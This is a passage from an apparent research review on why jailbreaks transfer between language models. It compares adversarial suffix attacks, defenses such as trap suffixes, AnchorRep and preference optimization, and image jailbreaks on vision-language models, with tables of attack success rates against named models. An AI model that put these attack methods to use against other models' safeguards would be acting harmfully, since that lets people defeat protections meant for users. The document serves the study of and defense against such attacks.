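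In *TrapSuffix*, Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) had slightly more success against the resistant models with a newer attack designed to produce transferable suffixes. They counted only full compliance as a success.

| Target | Prepared on Qwen-2.5-7B | Prepared on Llama-3-8B | Prepared on Vicuna-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 6% | 10% | 10% |
| Gemma-7B | 6% | 10% | 4% |
| Qwen2-14B | 3% | 16% | 2% |
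| Yi-1.5-9B-Chat | 25% | 47% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22% | 20% | 1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5% | 14% | 2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4% | 11% | 3% |

Yi was the easiest target for all three surrogates, which indicates a target effect. Gemini's results look more like a pair effect because the Vicuna suffixes almost never worked on it but worked very well on Yi. Sharing a model family gave no obvious advantage, as attacks from Qwen-2.5-7B succeeded on only 3% of requests to Qwen2-14B. Vicuna was the worst of the three surrogates for attacking GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is evidence against the idea that imitating ChatGPT makes it especially suitable for this, although OpenAI may have changed GPT-3.5 Turbo since 2023.

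Direct attacks have defeated models that resist transferred suffixes or GCG. Zou and colleagues had an 84% success rate on new requests to Llama2-7B-Chat. A later random search had an 85% success rate on Llama-3-8B, where Du and colleagues reached only 7% with GCG.

### Other differences between the groups

The resistant models differed from the others in more than preference optimization. Google and Meta made four of the six resistant models, and had far larger budgets than the academic groups behind models such as Koala and Vicuna. The two companies' models were probably also trained on more and better safety examples and tested more before release.

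Starling is an exception, because a smaller team made it by further training an existing open model. According to its model card, Nexusflow's *Starling-LM-7B-beta* was trained from OpenChat-3.5-0106, which is based on Mistral-7B. Meade and colleagues had tested an earlier OpenChat-3.5 release, which had no preference optimization, and found that it also resisted some transferred suffixes. Starling may therefore have inherited part of its resistance. Another possible explanation is that the surrogates in that test, Vicuna and Guanaco, descend from Meta's LLaMA models rather than from Mistral. Suffixes optimized on a Mistral-based surrogate might have transferred better.

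Ancestry can't explain Llama2-7B-Chat's resistance in the same way. Meade and colleagues used a version of Vicuna that also descends from Llama 2, yet suffixes crafted on it failed against Llama2-7B-Chat. The resistance must come largely from training after the two models diverged, or from how the researchers ran the models.

Meade and colleagues did not run all the models with the same system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. Llama 2, OpenChat and Starling shared a long one telling them to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content. Vicuna and Guanaco had a neutral one that asked only for helpful, detailed and polite answers. The safety prompt could explain some of OpenChat's resistance, but it probably doesn't fully explain the resistance of the preference-optimized group, because Gemma resisted without a system prompt. Meade and colleagues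 also trained DistilLlama2, Saferpaca and SelfAlign with the safety prompt, and direct attacks succeeded against all three.

Results from commercial models are even harder to interpret. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4. They left both models out of their main analysis because OpenAI could have patched them or added filters without saying so. Du and colleagues tested two such filters, GuardReasoner and WildGuard, which are separate models that screen for harmful content. Each cut the average success rate of suffix attacks from 53% to about 1% or less without any change to the target model.

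### Method, content and amount of training

Preference optimization might protect a model better than supervised fine-tuning because of what each method does to the probability of a harmful response. GCG tries to minimize

$$L(x) = -\log p(y\mid x),$$

where $x$ is the request with its suffix and $y$ is a compliant opening. Suppose one model gives the compliant opening a probability of 0.001 before the attack, and another gives it a probability of one in a billion. Both will refuse almost every time, and a benchmark of plain requests would score them as equally safe. To raise the probability to one half, however, a suffix has to lower the loss by 6.2 on the first model and by 20.0 on the second.

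Supervised fine-tuning on refusals has little reason to go beyond the first case. It rewards the model for giving the refusal a high probability, and once that probability is 0.999, there is almost nothing left to gain. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of preference optimization, compares a preferred response $y_w$ with a rejected one $y_l$:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p(y_w\mid x)}{p_0(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{p(y_l\mid x)}{p_0(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right).$$

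Here $p_0$ is the model before this training, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to $p_0$. If the rejected response is a harmful answer, training can reduce the loss by making that answer less and less likely. With $\beta = 0.1$, a typical value, the pressure to widen the bracketed difference is still about a quarter of its original strength when that difference reaches 20.

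This hypothesis applies only if the training pairs include harmful answers. Pairs that compare tone or accuracy would not directly train the model against harmful answers. RLHF, another form of preference optimization, trains the model on its own responses using a learned score, so it penalizes a harmful answer only if the model produces one during training. The content of the data could therefore matter as much as the method.

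DistilLlama2 and Llama2-7B-Chat differed in both training method and data, so comparing them cannot show which one explains the difference in their resistance to attacks. The imitation data used to train DistilLlama2 contained good answers but no rejected ones, and came mostly from ordinary user conversations. Meade and colleagues trained on it for only one pass. A model trained on many more refusals, including refusals of requests with strange suffixes, might have resisted attacks longer even without preference optimization.

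A cleaner experiment would start from one base model and one set of preference pairs. One copy would train on the preferred responses alone and another on the full pairs, for the same number of steps. Varying the number of safety examples would show whether quantity matters, and replacing the harmful rejected responses with merely unhelpful ones would show whether their content matters. Each copy would then need to be tested on adversarial suffixes crafted on several surrogate models.

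### Adversarial training and trap suffixes

Adversarial training would teach a chatbot to refuse requests that contain attacks. Zou and colleagues raised the possibility in 2023 but left open whether it would work without making the model less capable.

Adversarial training takes much more computation for text than for images. An image attack needs only a few gradient steps, but *On the Safety of Open-Sourced Large Language Models* estimated that 500 rounds of GCG, which searches for adversarial suffixes, took about 12 hours on two high-end processors. Generating new suffixes throughout training is therefore rarely practical. Alternatives include perturbing the model's embeddings or activations, which can change in small steps, and training on random suffixes, which requires no search.

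Du and colleagues took the second approach in a defense that fine-tunes a small adapter, an add-on to the model's weights. They chose 100 rare "trap" tokens, generated random suffixes, and made a copy of each suffix with a trap token inserted. If $L(S)$ is the attacker's loss for an ordinary suffix and $L(S')$ the loss for its trapped copy, two of the training terms are

$$\max\big(0,\; L(S')-L(S)+\gamma\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \ell_{\text{safe}}-L(S'),$$

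where $\gamma$ and $\ell_{\text{safe}}$ are constants. One term makes trapped suffixes look better to the attacker than ordinary ones. The other raises the loss for trapped suffixes so that they are less likely to work. When both terms are positive, $L(S')$ cancels out of their sum, which becomes $\ell_{\text{safe}}+\gamma-L(S)$. Training can then reduce the sum only by raising the loss for ordinary suffixes, so it makes compliance less likely with or without a trap.

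Two further terms steer the attacker's gradient toward the trap tokens and train the model to give trapped requests a harmless answer that isn't a refusal. An attacker who judges success only by the absence of an apology would then stop too early. Training on ordinary instructions helps the model keep its general abilities.

The paper's abstract reports an average success rate below 0.01%, but its listed results average about 1%. Even that figure excludes successful jailbreaks whose suffix contains a trap token, because Du and colleagues count these as caught. The table gives averages over Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-13B, with 100 requests to each. The last column adds the excluded jailbreaks back, using the paper's counts.

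| Direct attack | No defense | Defended, as reported | Defended, all jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 35% | 2% | 3% |
| Probe (a faster version of GCG) | 30% | 2% | 2% |
| AutoDAN (a genetic algorithm) | 46% | 0.3% | 1% |
| JSAA (a random search) | 85% | 2% | 5% |
| Attack designed for transfer | 69% | 0% | 30% |
| Average | 53% | 1% | 8% |

The defense still helps a lot by this stricter count, but the attack designed for transfer succeeds on almost a third of requests. Recognizing a trap token afterwards prevents harm only if the company checks for it and blocks the response. Du and colleagues took their training requests from JailbreakBench, the same collection of 100 requests they used for testing, so the defense may be less effective on unfamiliar requests.

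In the transfer test, suffixes optimized on each of the three undefended models had a zero success rate against the defended version of the same model. Excluding trapped suffixes probably matters little here, since a random 20-token suffix has at most about a 2% chance of containing one of 100 trap tokens in a vocabulary of more than 100,000. The two versions differ only by an adapter of about 16 megabytes, so attacks can fail to transfer even between models that share an architecture, a tokenizer and pretraining.

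It isn't clear which part of the training stopped the GCG suffixes. Du and colleagues did not test an adapter trained only on ordinary instructions, which would show whether any small change to the weights is enough to break them. GCG still succeeded on none of 25 requests when any one or two of the four defensive terms were left out, compared with 16% for the undefended model. With so few requests, a true success rate as high as about 11% could still produce no successes.

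The transfer test also used only one surrogate for each defended model, so it can't show whether the model resists transferred attacks in general or only those from that surrogate. If the defense makes compliance less likely with any suffix, attacks from unrelated surrogates should fail as well, whereas if it only changes which suffixes work, attacks crafted on a differently trained surrogate might still succeed.

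Attackers who knew the trap tokens and avoided them had no success either, even with 4,000 optimization steps. But these tests used GCG on Qwen-2.5-7B, where it succeeded only 28% of the time even without the defense. JSAA succeeded 94% of the time on the same undefended model, so it would have been a harder test.

The defense can also change how useful a model is as a surrogate. Suffixes optimized on the defended Qwen model succeeded against Yi-1.5-9B-Chat 51% of the time, compared with 25% for suffixes optimized on the undefended version. Defending Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-13B instead reduced transfer to Yi from nearly half of requests to 11% and 15%, respectively.

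### Training models to reason about safety rules

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and developers can train them to consider safety rules there. OpenAI calls its version deliberative alignment. *STAR-1* (2025) applied a similar idea using only 1,000 training examples. It started from models that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek's R1.

The average safety score rose from 45.4 to 93.3 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and from 55.7 to 94.6 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. The standard instruction-tuned versions scored 80.7 and 85.0. Reasoning scores fell slightly, from 60.4 to 57.4 for Qwen and from 56.3 to 55.2 for Llama.

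Part of the safety score comes from WildJailbreak, a set of ready-made jailbreak prompts. Qwen's score on it improved from 50.0 to 87.6 and Llama's from 53.2 to 92.8. Since nobody tailored these prompts to the two models, the improvement is some evidence of resistance to transferred jailbreaks in ordinary language. It doesn't establish resistance to optimized suffixes, which transferred easily to Saferpaca even though that model had twice as many safety examples and refused nearly all plain requests.

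The reasoning may contribute less than the examples do. Training another copy on the same 1,000 requests, with the final answers but no reasoning, would measure how much the reasoning adds. Gluch and colleagues' result on extra computation at answering time gives some theoretical grounds to expect the reasoning to help.

Tests with existing suffixes could also exaggerate the benefit. GCG usually optimizes a suffix to make the reply begin by complying, but a reasoning model begins with its chain of thought. A suffix prepared on an ordinary chatbot may fail only because it was optimized for the wrong part of the output. An attacker might remove that protection by optimizing the suffix on a surrogate that also reasons before answering.

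## Similarity between language models: correlations and interventions

The same jailbreaks may work on two language models because the models represent text in similar ways. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2026) argues for this explanation over incidental flaws in safety training. Alternatively, some models may be vulnerable to attacks crafted on any model. If those models happened to resemble one another, similarity could correlate with transfer without causing it.

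### Ranking jailbreaks across 20 models

Angell and colleagues tested 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 kinds of jailbreak to 313 harmful requests and sampled ten responses from each model to each of the resulting 10,329 prompts, about two million in all. They measured nearest-neighbor similarity on harmless prompts, so that two models would not score as similar merely because they refuse the same requests.

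They then measured how well a jailbreak's strength on the surrogate predicts its success on the target, using the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Suppose we pick at random one jailbreak that succeeds on the target and one that fails, with strengths $s_+$ and $s_-$ on the surrogate. Then

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\Pr(s_+>s_-)+\tfrac12\Pr(s_+=s_-).$$

An AUROC of 1 means every successful jailbreak was stronger on the surrogate than every failed one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUROC does not measure how often the target fails. In the invented example below, five jailbreaks have strengths of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 on the surrogate.

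| Target | Strengths of the jailbreaks that succeed | Success rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 20% | 1 |
| Q | 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 | 80% | 1 |
| R | 0.9, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 | 80% | 0.25 |

P is much safer than Q, but the surrogate ranks the jailbreaks perfectly for both. The AUROC therefore leaves out most of the target effect. It comes close to measuring a pair effect, namely whether the jailbreaks that work best on one model are the ones that work on the other.

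Pairs of very similar models always had a high AUROC, but so did some pairs of dissimilar ones. In a talk on the work, Angell (2026) called the correlation loose. The AUROC may be high for dissimilar models partly because the 33 kinds of jailbreak differ so much in quality. A jailbreak that gets a useless answer from every model will rank low on all of them.

The correlation was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but only six of the 20 models are that large, which leaves 15 pairs. Three of those six are versions of Llama with 70 billion parameters.

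An audience member at the talk objected that, before and after refusal training, a model would represent harmless prompts almost identically but respond very differently to harmful ones. Angell accepted that such counterexamples are possible. He replied that similarity on harmless prompts is a weaker kind of similarity, so finding a correlation with it is a stronger result.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

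Angell and colleagues connect their result to the Platonic representation hypothesis of Huh and colleagues. According to this hypothesis, models trained on different data, and even on different kinds of input, converge on the same representation of the world as they become more capable. If this is right and similarity causes transfer, jailbreaks should transfer more widely as models improve. A company would then gain little protection from using its own data or architecture.

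Agreement on nearest neighbors is a suitable measure of similarity for this argument, because it is the kind of convergence that remained after Gröger and colleagues corrected for chance. But the 20 models come from only three developers and probably learned from much of the same web text. Vu, Li and colleagues found that training on shared data makes models' representations more similar, so we can't tell from the correlation whether the models converged because they represent the same world or because they learned from the same data. Similarity between the models also rarely exceeded 0.5, the score for two models that share about two-thirds of their nearest neighbors.

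### Personas and ciphers

Persona jailbreaks, which ask the model to play a character, transferred far more often than ciphers, which disguise the wording of the request. Angell and colleagues suggest that attacks in natural language exploit representations that many models share, while ciphers depend on quirks of individual models.

Part of the difference may arise simply because some target models can't decode the cipher. Angell noted that a model may misunderstand a disguised request and give an answer that is useless to the attacker. Comparing only models that can decode harmless messages in the same cipher would show how much of the difference remains.

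### Making one model more like another

To test whether similarity causes transfer, Angell and colleagues trained three student models to imitate another model's answers to harmless requests while preserving the students' own refusals. The imitated model then became the target. In the pair that changed most, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, which means the share of nearest neighbors in common rose from about 44% to 59%. In the other two pairs, it rose by 0.10 to 0.12. Similarity hardly changed when student and target already belonged to the same family.

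Transfer rose in all three pairs, for both the fixed set of jailbreaks and new suffixes optimized on the student. The gains were larger for the larger models. But these two results support different conclusions.

For the fixed set, neither the jailbreaks nor the target changed, so each jailbreak worked as well on the target as before. Angell and colleagues averaged only the jailbreaks that were strong on the student, and training changed which ones those were. Suppose two jailbreaks are strong on the student and score 0.1 and 0.7 on the target, for an average of 0.4. If training makes the student resist the first, only the second is counted and the average rises to 0.7. The student now better predicts which existing jailbreaks will work on the target.

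The new suffixes are better evidence because the attacks themselves differed. But imitation changes more than a model's representations. The search optimized each suffix to elicit a reply in the student's own words, and after training those words were probably closer to what the target would write. That alone could make a suffix transfer better. A comparison with students trained to imitate a third model would also help test whether this kind of training makes a model a better surrogate in general.

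Angell and colleagues acknowledge that transfer didn't closely track similarity during training either. Similarity jumped early and then leveled off. They suggest the two differed because they measured similarity at only one layer, whereas transfer depends on the whole model.

A model can also acquire resistance by imitating another model. One well-known persona jailbreak had an average strength of almost 0.9 against Qwen-2.5-7B, but Angell reported that it became much weaker as Qwen learned to imitate Llama-3.1-8B, which resists it. He cautioned against generalizing from this case, and the models differed unusually widely on this jailbreak. DistilLlama2, which Meade and colleagues trained to imitate Llama 2, learned Llama 2's refusals but remained easy to attack directly. Imitation may therefore make a model more resistant to a familiar prompt without making it any harder to break with an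 optimized one.

### Opposite correlations within and between families

Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorRep*, looked for the same relationship using GCG suffixes. They optimized suffixes for 100 harmful requests on each surrogate and tested them on the other models. They compared success rates with CKA computed from harmful prompts at the middle layer.

Within model families, the rank correlation between CKA and transfer was +0.91. Between families it was −0.34, so more similar models tended to share fewer successful attacks. Three other measures of similarity also correlated positively with transfer within families and negatively between them.

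A difference between targets can explain much of both results. The table shows the average of the published success rates for the two largest families, excluding attacks on the surrogate itself.

| | Mistral-family targets | Llama-family targets |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-family surrogates | 49% | 9% |
| Llama-family surrogates | 43% | 8% |

Changing the surrogate's family moves the success rate by six points at most, while changing the target's family moves it by 35 points or more. Llama targets were no more vulnerable to attacks crafted on Llama surrogates than to attacks crafted on Mistral surrogates.

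Most of the evidence for the positive correlation comes from comparing Mistral pairs with Llama pairs. CKA rounds to 1.00 for every pair in the Mistral family but is as low as 0.92 in the Llama family. Each of the 15 Mistral pairs also had more transfer, averaged over both directions, than any of the other 11 same-family pairs. If the 15 also ranked highest on CKA, the difference between the two groups would alone produce a correlation of about 0.73, even if similarity were unrelated to transfer within each group.

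Between families, the same easy targets reverse the sign of the correlation between similarity and transfer. The Llama models arrange harmful prompts much as the Qwen and Yi models do, with scores of 0.72 to 0.84 on one of the other measures, but transfer between Llama and those two families averages only 8%. The Mistral models score at most 0.14 with any of these models, yet transfer averages 27% because attacks on the Mistral models succeed so often.

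The choice of models also strengthened the correlation. Wertheizer and colleagues excluded Hermes-2, a Mistral-family model, because its suffixes worked well on related models but their suffixes rarely worked on it. With Hermes-2 included, the correlation within families falls to +0.78. Its resistance is a real effect and clearly shows that closely related models can differ greatly as targets. Wertheizer and colleagues also defined families partly by similarity, placing Baichuan2 in the Llama family although a different company developed it.

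Some evidence suggests a pair effect between very close relatives. Starling and its parent model, OpenChat, have almost identical representations. Suffixes from OpenChat succeeded on Starling 78% of the time, compared with at most 58% for suffixes from any other model. Suffixes from Starling succeeded on OpenChat 73% of the time, compared with at most 57% for those from any other model. Similarity may therefore matter most when one model is a lightly modified version of the other.

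### Targets that resist every surrogate, and one that resists none

Llama-3 and Phi-2 gave harmful responses to at most 1% of the attacks from any surrogate. So did Llama-2, except that its own suffixes succeeded 23% of the time. NeuralChat gave harmful responses to 60% to 82% of the attacks from every surrogate. These differences come from the target model, and similarity cannot explain them. NeuralChat and Hermes-2 have a similarity of 0.97, yet other models' suffixes succeeded on Hermes-2 only 8% to 19% of the time.

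Wertheizer and colleagues count incoherent replies as failed attacks, so Phi-2's attack success rate of zero could partly reflect an inability to give useful answers. They also don't subtract the success rate of plain requests, which may inflate NeuralChat's figures.

If NeuralChat's developers used preference optimization only for general helpfulness, its failure would suggest that the content of the training pairs matters more than the method. But Wertheizer and colleagues don't describe its tuning, so their results can't show which matters more.

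Starling is more informative because it was one of the preference-optimized models that resisted transferred suffixes in Meade and colleagues' tests, yet here the attacks succeeded 34% to 78% of the time. The safety prompt in the earlier tests may explain part of the difference, and the two groups may have used different releases of Starling. Either way, preference optimization did not reliably protect it.

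### AnchorRep as a defense

Wertheizer and colleagues tried to reduce transfer by making a model less similar to others. Their defense trains a small adapter that pushes the model's representations of harmful requests away from those of an anchor, an unmodified model from another family. Training minimizes a weighted sum of five terms:

$$\mathcal L=\gamma L_{\mathrm{CKA}}+\alpha L_{\mathrm{refusal}}+\beta L_{\mathrm{coherency}}+\varepsilon L_{\mathrm{KL}}+\delta L_{\mathrm{LM}}.$$

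The $\gamma$ term is the CKA with the anchor at the middle layer. The $\alpha$ term moves the model's activations on harmful requests toward the refusal direction, which separates activations when the model refuses from those when it complies. The $\delta$ term trains the model to write refusals. The $\beta$ and $\varepsilon$ terms keep the model's activations and output on harmless requests close to the original. Training uses 30 harmful requests and no attacks, and takes 15 to 30 minutes on one processor.

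The next table gives results for about 2,000 attacks from 20 surrogates, including the undefended version of each model. Over-refusal is the share of harmless but dangerous-looking requests that the model refuses.

| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Over-refusal before | Over-refusal after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 36.0% | 1.1% | 22.1% | 26.2% |
| Vicuna-7B | 2.9% | 0% | 28.0% | 34.1% |
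| Llama-3-8B | 1.5% | 0.4% | 66.0% | 58.3% |
| Phi-3-medium | 1.3% | 0% | 51.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen-1.5-14B | 1.1% | 1.0% | 50.1% | 56.3% |

Only Mistral had much transfer to begin with, so the results for the other four models provide little evidence of how well the defense works. Some of the suffixes were also weak. Those optimized on Vicuna for this test succeeded on Vicuna itself only 5% of the time, whereas another GCG run against it reached 86%.

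The success rates are based on human checks of the automatic judge's decisions. The checkers rejected many apparent jailbreaks of the defended models because the replies, such as plans for an imaginary device, were fluent but useless to an attacker. These rejections made little difference for Mistral, but the improvement for Llama-3 in the table depends on them. By the automatic judge's decisions alone, Llama-3's rate was 2.5% before the defense and 2.9% after. The paper's figures are also inconsistent in places, with a human-checked rate of 1.1% for the defended Llama-3 in its main results.

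On HarmBench, a different collection of harmful requests, transfer to Mistral fell from 11.8% to 2.0%, while transfer to Qwen-1.5-14B rose slightly, from 5.4% to 6.4%.

### Rival defenses and costs

Wertheizer and colleagues retrained four other defenses that alter a model's internal representations and compared them on Mistral and Llama-3. These are the results for Mistral, where about a third of transferred attacks succeeded without a defense.

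| Defense | Transferred attacks | Garbled replies | Change in over-refusal (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit Breakers | 1.0% | 22.1% | −2.4 |
| RMU | 33.9% | 0.4% | +0.2 |
| RepBend | 1.9% | 10.0% | +9.9 |
| CRL | 1.8% | 33.6% | +17.6 |
| AnchorRep | 1.0% | 0% | +4.1 |

Three other defenses stopped transfer about as well as AnchorRep, so a defense can work without targeting similarity with another model. AnchorRep's advantage is that it did less damage. CRL, for instance, lowered Mistral's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 32 points.

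The comparison probably favors AnchorRep, though. Wertheizer and colleagues developed it over about 300 training runs and chose separate settings for each model, but used published settings for the other methods. The count of garbled replies also comes from harmless requests that look dangerous. Circuit Breakers garbled 77% of these replies on Llama-3 but lowered the model's score for ordinary conversation by only 0.18 points out of ten. It may mainly garble replies to requests it mistakes for harmful ones, which is closer to over-refusal than to a general breakdown.

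AnchorRep is sensitive to small changes. Applying the similarity term one layer earlier in Llama-3 raised attack success to between 13% and 22%, depending on the surrogate, which is far worse than having no defense. The same change in Mistral raised over-refusal by 51 points. A company would have to tune and test the defense separately for each model.

### Direct attacks on the defended models

Attackers with access to the defended weights could still break most of the models. Each cell in the table gives the success rate before and after the defense.

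| Direct attack | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna | Qwen-1.5 | Phi-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 2% → 2% | 76% → 40% | 86% → 54% | 42% → 10% | 54% → 42% |
| Changes to embeddings | 68% → 40% | 82% → 40% | 94% → 88% | 90% → 86% | 60% → 52% |
| PAIR | 50% → 0% | 76% → 66% | 54% → 40% | 20% → 18% | 48% → 38% |
| AutoDAN | 4% → 0% | 76% → 2% | 48% → 10% | 0% → 0% | 76% → 64% |
| TAP | 50% → 42% | 58% → 58% | 70% → 56% | 14% → 12% | 48% → 48% |

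A model can have a low transfer rate and still be vulnerable to direct attacks. No transferred suffix succeeded on the defended version of Phi-3, but every direct attack succeeded at least 38% of the time.

PAIR and TAP use another language model to rewrite the request in ordinary language, and AnchorRep did little against TAP on any model. Angell and colleagues found that persona jailbreaks, which are also in ordinary language, transfer far better than ciphers. But AnchorRep's transfer tests used only GCG suffixes, so its resistance to the jailbreaks most likely to transfer is unknown.

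### Removing the similarity term

If shared geometry caused transfer to Mistral, removing the similarity term from the defense should have allowed some of the attacks to succeed again. Wertheizer and colleagues varied the similarity term's weight, $\gamma$, and held the other four terms fixed.

| $\gamma$ | Transferred attacks | Change in over-refusal (points) | CKA with anchor, harmful requests | CKA with anchor, same requests with suffixes |
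|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +32.4 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| 0.18 | 0% | +76.4 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| 0.35 | 0% | +50.9 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| 0.7 (chosen) | 1.1% | +4.1 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| 1.4 | 0.5% | +49.0 | 0.20 | 0.31 |

Transfer fell to zero even without the similarity term. At the chosen weight, the term limited the rise in over-refusal to 4 points instead of 32. Wertheizer and colleagues call it a containment mechanism that keeps the refusal training from spreading to harmless requests. This is useful, but it differs from blocking attacks by removing shared geometry.

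The last column is especially hard to reconcile with the geometric explanation. On requests with adversarial suffixes, Mistral was about as similar to the anchor with the term (0.35) as without it (0.36). The term did make Mistral less similar to the anchor on plain harmful requests, but attackers send requests with suffixes.

When the researchers removed each of the five terms in turn, transferred attacks succeeded again only without the term that trains the model to write refusals. The success rate rose to 6%, even though the similarity term was still at full strength and similarity to the anchor on suffixed requests was just 0.22. This version of Mistral was therefore more vulnerable than the chosen version, despite being less similar to the anchor on those requests.

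These experiments are too noisy to rule out a role for similarity. They cover one model, and over-refusal fluctuates as $\gamma$ increases. Two rows for very different weights on the refusal direction are identical in every column, so at least one is probably an error. Without the similarity term, Mistral refused more than half of harmless but dangerous-looking requests, so it may have resisted attacks simply because it was so cautious. Wertheizer and colleagues report that the similarity term on its own also reduces attack success, but at full strength it degrades harmless replies too, and a garbled reply counts as a failed attack.

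It is also unclear how much the similarity term could affect each training step. The paper reports 8 to 16 prompts per CKA calculation in one place and 2 to 4 in another. With two prompts, subtracting the average leaves two opposite vectors in each model. The two models' tables of similarities then differ only in scale, so CKA is always 1 and training cannot lower it. The term evidently had some effect on Mistral, but any steps with only two prompts contributed nothing to that effect.

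### Does shared geometry cause transfer?

AnchorRep protected Mistral about equally well against attacks from different models. Attack success fell from 47% to 1% for suffixes from Qwen, from 45% to 0% for those from Zephyr, a close relative of Mistral, and from 42% to 1% for those from Falcon. If AnchorRep worked by removing what Mistral shared with its anchor, Qwen-1.5-7B, it should have protected Mistral best against attacks from Qwen and similar models. The general protection looks more like a target effect, which refusal training could produce without any change in similarity.

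Wertheizer and colleagues propose instead that the defense protects generally because successful suffixes all push a model along one shared direction, and moving away from any anchor disrupts that direction. In support, they found that a suffix optimized for one request worked on other requests to Mistral 51% of the time on average, and that the defense reduced this rate to 1.8%. But the rate was below 1% on undefended Llama-3 and Vicuna, and they conclude that this kind of transfer comes from insufficient safety training rather than from a fundamental property of the models' representations. That conclusion fits the target effects in their data better than it fits a geometry common to all language models.

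The distillation experiments remain the best evidence that similarity matters, because Angell and colleagues deliberately increased it and the new suffixes transferred better. But they did so by changing the surrogate, so the result is about how an attacker can improve an attack. It doesn't show that a company can protect a model by making it less similar to others. An attacker might restore the similarity by training a surrogate to imitate the defended model.

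A direct test would be to train two versions of Mistral to the same level of over-refusal, one with the similarity term and one without, and attack both from several surrogates. If shared geometry causes attacks to transfer, the version trained with the term should be more resistant, and should lose that advantage when the surrogate has been trained to imitate that version.

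## Attacks on inputs compared with attacks on internal representations

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested more than 40 vision-language models, which are language models that also take images as input. They found almost no transfer of altered images between these models. This is surprising because text jailbreaks often transfer between language models, and altered images often transfer between classifiers.

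In most of the models, a vision encoder turned the image into a list of vectors. A small network, the projector, converted these to the size of the language model's token vectors, and the language model processed them together with the text. Schaeffer and colleagues optimized each image so that the surrogate would give useful answers to many different harmful requests, and they had Claude 3 Opus judge the answers.

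Thirty models each served as the only surrogate for crafting an attack image. Each image worked on its own surrogate after fewer than 500 gradient steps, whether or not the model's language component had gone through safety training. None worked on any other model, even one with the same vision encoder or language model. Since all the surrogates were easy to attack directly, the resistance to transfer depended on the pairing of surrogate and target, not on any model being hard to attack in general.

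Ensemble attacks, which help against image classifiers, did not help here. For each of three sets of eight models, images optimized on the set jailbroke all eight models and none outside it. Attacking eight models took about as many steps as attacking one, so adding models seems to have hardly narrowed the search.

### Exceptions among near-identical models

Attacks transferred partially between nearly identical models. Schaeffer and colleagues tested four models that started from the same encoder, language model and random projector weights and differed only in how much extra data they were trained on. An image optimized on the model with the least extra data raised the score for harmful answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60% on the other three, compared with 87.5% on the model it was optimized on.

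More training on the same data also weakened the attack. The surrogate had made one pass through its training data. After three passes, the same model scored about 40% under the attack, not much above its 30% without it.

Changing the order of training removed transfer completely. The surrogate's projector and language model had trained together from the start, while the target's projector had first trained alone, so the two projectors began joint training from different weights. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that transfer depends critically on how the encoder's output enters the language model.

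Ensembles did help when the surrogates were very similar to the target. Images optimized on eight of nine near-identical models scored close to the maximum on the ninth, except when the ninth was the model whose projector had been trained alone. However, few outside attackers would have eight near-copies of a company's model.

*Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (Rando, Korevaar and colleagues, 2024) studied a different design, early-fusion models such as Meta's Chameleon, which convert both images and text into discrete tokens and process them in a single network. Jailbreak images also failed to transfer between Chameleon models, while text suffixes partly transferred.

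One possible reason is that an image gives the attacker too much freedom. By the reasoning of Schaeffer and colleagues, a suffix of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 160,000 can take about $10^{104}$ forms, whereas an image of 512 by 512 pixels can take about $10^{1{,}900{,}000}$. An optimizer can therefore find an image that exploits the peculiarities of the models it is run on, without finding a weakness that other models share.

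### Two networks with the same function and different internals

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues offer another explanation in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*. They distinguish data-space attacks, which change the input that all the models receive, from representation-space attacks, which change a model's internal activations directly. They hypothesize that data-space attacks can transfer between models, but that representation-space attacks can do so only if the two models' internal spaces line up.

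They prove this for a simple case. Let a network compute a representation $\phi(x)$ with $H$ dimensions and then an output $f(x) = w\cdot\phi(x)$, where $w$ is a fixed vector of weights. A second network uses the same representation after a rotation, with its output weights rotated to compensate:

$$\tilde\phi(x) = Q^{-1}\phi(x), \qquad \tilde w = Q^{\top}w.$$

The rotations cancel, so the two networks give the same output for every input. An attack that changes $x$ to $x+\delta$ therefore has exactly the same effect on both:

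$$\tilde w\cdot\tilde\phi(x+\delta) = w^{\top}Q\,Q^{-1}\phi(x+\delta) = w\cdot\phi(x+\delta).$$

Now suppose the attacker adds $\delta$ to the representation instead. The surrogate's output changes by $w\cdot\delta$, and the best attack of length $\epsilon$ points along $w$. The same vector changes the target's output by $\tilde w\cdot\delta = w\cdot Q\delta$, so the share of the effect that carries over is

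$$R = \frac{w\cdot Qw}{\lVert w\rVert^2} = \cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and its rotated version.

For example, let $w = (3,4)$ and $\phi(x) = (1,1)$. If $Q$ turns vectors by 90 degrees, the second network has $\tilde w = (4,-3)$ and $\tilde\phi(x) = (1,-1)$, and both networks output 7. Adding $(0.3, 0.4)$ to each network's representation raises the first network's output by $0.9+1.6 = 2.5$ and changes the second's by $1.2-1.2 = 0$.

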